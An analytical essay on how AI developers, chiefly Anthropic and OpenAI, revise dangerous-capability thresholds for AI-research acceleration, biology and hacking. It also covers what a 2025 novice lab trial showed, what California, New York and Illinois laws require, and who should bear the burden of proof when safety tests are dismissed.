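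METR (2026) published two versions of its review in May because it expected Anthropic to correct the report in response to the first. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without completely replacing researchers.

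### Rewording the AI-research threshold

Anthropic also changed the threshold itself several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | It splits this into automating entry-level research and dramatically speeding up progress |
| February 2026 | It rewrites the policy and describes the speed-up as two years of 2018–2024 progress in one |
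| April 2026 | It specifies that AI capabilities must improve twice as fast, not that researchers must be twice as productive |
| July 2026 | It excludes cases where progress is steady or slowing, even if AI is making it much faster than it would otherwise be |

The April wording makes a large difference. In the policy's example, models normally gain a factor of 9 in a year, from 3 times as much computation and algorithms that are 3 times as efficient. Doubling the rate of progress would mean two years' gains in one, or a factor of 81. Researchers could become twice as productive without progress speeding up nearly that much. Anthropic called the April update minor on its website, but in the change log it reported "some substantive changes" to this threshold.

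The July revision is harder to judge. If progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without AI, but AI keeps it level, then AI has doubled the pace, yet the revised threshold is not met. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a level trend may stay level. This reason concerns what the threshold is meant to measure, and it would be just as good if every model were far below the threshold. But the revision made the threshold harder to meet when models were close to it, and it took effect a week before the cut-off date for the next risk report. A developer in this position can answer the suspicion that it revised the threshold to avoid meeting it by judging the same models under both wordings and publishing both results.

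That report appeared in August. By then Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had saturated, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. No one can measure research progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, reads METR's findings as showing that the threshold has now been crossed (*AI is dramatically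 accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

On 9 November Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports the new model's safety tests, said with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day the company told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner explains that the two statements are compatible because the second rests on what Anthropic expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this, since it counts acceleration that the company will "observe or expect". This is reasonable because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. But outsiders can't check the forecasts, which are among the material Anthropic redacted from METR's work.

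The most important revision may have been to what Anthropic commits to do once a model passes, which a comparison of the tests and thresholds alone would not show. Before February 2026, Anthropic had committed to keeping the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The rewritten policy separates the company's own plans, such as logging all critical AI development and publishing reviewed risk reports, from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research group on AI governance, says it is better to be honest about such limits than to keep promises that won't be followed, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

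### Biology and hacking

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. In March 2025, Anthropic described a higher threshold as substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. Since May 2026, the criterion has been whether a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic will now consider only that scenario.

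Written biology tests no longer settle these questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, reports expert red-teaming and trials with human participants alongside the automated tests. In June, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 placed that model at CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this judgement much less clear than before.

To test Mythos 5.2, Anthropic asked teams to use it on substitute problems, one of which involved viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In the virus exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated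 how new its ideas were. Anthropic judged that the model stayed below the CB-2 threshold.

Mowshowitz agrees, since he thinks such a modest improvement is unlikely to have made the difference. But he asks what number would have triggered the threshold, and doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in advance. His question matters because the time saved nearly doubled while feasibility stayed low, and without a number set beforehand, a developer can decide afterwards which measure counts. The policy acknowledges that Anthropic "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide. Anthropic could still have made a limited commitment, such as treating any report rated 5 or higher for feasibility as a reason for outside review.

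Hacking tests have become too easy even faster. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said his company's agents had beaten every public test within four weeks. Slater sells AI-driven security testing, so he has an interest in saying this. Anthropic's policy has no hacking threshold. The company restricted Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking skills, but according to the system card, the policy did not require this. The restriction may have been wise, but the public couldn't have predicted it from the policy and can't tell what result would lead to another.

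### When a laboratory trial contradicts a written test

By 2025, models had outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but nobody knew how much the models helped people in a laboratory. To find out, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with the internet alone or with both the internet and AI models (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They registered their analysis plan before learning which group each novice was in, and independent judges assessed the results.

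The models made no significant difference to how many people completed the core set of tasks, with 5.2% completing it with the models and 6.6% without. Only nine people completed it in all, so the trial couldn't measure the effect on completion precisely. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points lower with the models to 6 points higher, and a 6-point increase would nearly double the rate without them. The novices with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not significantly. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

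This is good evidence against the claim that a high score on a written test meant large practical help for novices in mid-2025. The written scores still showed that the models contained a lot of biological knowledge. The trial also provides little evidence about CB-2, because novices' failure to finish a standard procedure with a model's help shows almost nothing about what a well-funded team of experts could do with it.

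A trial should override a written test only for the kind of user and task it studied, and only if the participants could use the model effectively and the trial was large enough to detect an effect that would matter. A developer that wants to dismiss a pass because of a trial should say in advance how much help it would consider dangerous, and check that the trial's uncertainty interval excludes that much help. The pooled result doesn't rule out a 50% increase in success, so it can't justify dismissing a pass if an increase that large would be worrying.

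A trial that finds no effect also goes out of date quickly, because its result applies only to models that are no more capable than the ones tested. A finding that a model gives dangerous help lasts longer, since stronger models will probably give at least as much. The trial took place in the summer of 2025, and by the time its results appeared the following February, developers had already released better models. Researchers could extend the finding to a new model if it scored about the same as the old ones on a cheap written test, but only until that test is saturated. After that, they would need to repeat a reassuring trial for each clearly stronger model, which may be impossible when trials take months.

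### OpenAI's framework

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* pairs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance that suggest a model may have a dangerous capability. A score above a threshold leads to a deeper investigation, which can include expert red-teaming and trials with people. This suits rule-out tests, which are designed to show that a model lacks a capability, because a pass prompts further investigation without counting as proof of danger.

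OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had similarly added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold requiring them.

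OpenAI can also loosen its rules. The 2025 version dropped the old Medium level, for which SWE-bench Verified had been a key measure. It also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

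### What the law asks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess whether a model has reached a dangerous capability. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

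The law therefore requires a stated reason but sets no standard for how good that reason must be. It doesn't require developers to apply the old threshold to current models, or to publish the justification before the change takes effect. Anthropic's own rules are stricter on timing, since they require the company to publish each new version, with a list of changes, by the date that version takes effect. The company also keeps earlier versions online.

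Anthropic notes in its policy that it deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents, and that its use of "catastrophic risk" doesn't follow the legal definition. So rewording a threshold in the policy doesn't necessarily change the document that the law covers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), it will require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 required developers to republish a framework after a material change, but not to justify the change. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

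Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). An audit could help a great deal, depending on its scope. If a developer loosens a threshold in March and an auditor checks in June whether the developer followed its framework, the auditor may find nothing wrong. To judge the revision, the auditor would need the old wording and the test results the developer had at the time. Anthropic already commissions a roughly annual outside review of its policy, but that review covers procedure rather than outcomes.

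### Who should have to prove what

It seems natural to put the burden of proof on whoever benefits from a revision. A developer that dismisses a safety test saves time and money, while other people bear much of the risk if the developer is wrong. The developer also holds most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. If outsiders had to prove that a dismissed test was sound, they would usually fail because they couldn't see enough of the evidence.

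It isn't always clear who benefits. When Anthropic declared that it had met the AI-research threshold, it accepted new scrutiny, but it was also writing a prospectus. Hiding a risk in a prospectus can bring lawsuits, and some investors may like to hear that AI is speeding up research. Under a rule based on who benefits, we would have to argue about motives before looking at the test.

A heavy burden could also backfire. Mowshowitz argues that developers should honour thresholds even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, and that it should be much harder than it is to loosen rules in response to a pending event. But he accepts that if rules could never be loosened, they could never be strict in the first place. Needless safeguards can do harm too, for example when they stop biologists from getting help with vaccines.

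It would be better to put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to remove a safeguard after a pass. They should have to show, using evidence other than the discredited test, that the danger is unlikely enough. A developer can keep the safeguards without saying that the model is dangerous. In the example of the leaked test, the developer can be right about the leak and still have to keep its safeguards, because the chance of danger is 10% and the safeguards are worthwhile whenever it is above 2%.

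Developers sometimes work this way already. According to the news site gentic.news, Anthropic put protections for both biology thresholds in place for Mythos 5, although it had concluded that the model was below the higher one. The site argues that a single high threshold biases developers towards concluding that a model has not crossed it, and suggests adding warning levels below it. A warning level would also make the burden easier to apply. A developer could agree in advance to add extra safeguards when a model reaches that level, and to keep them until the model has failed a new test that an outside reviewer has checked for validity.
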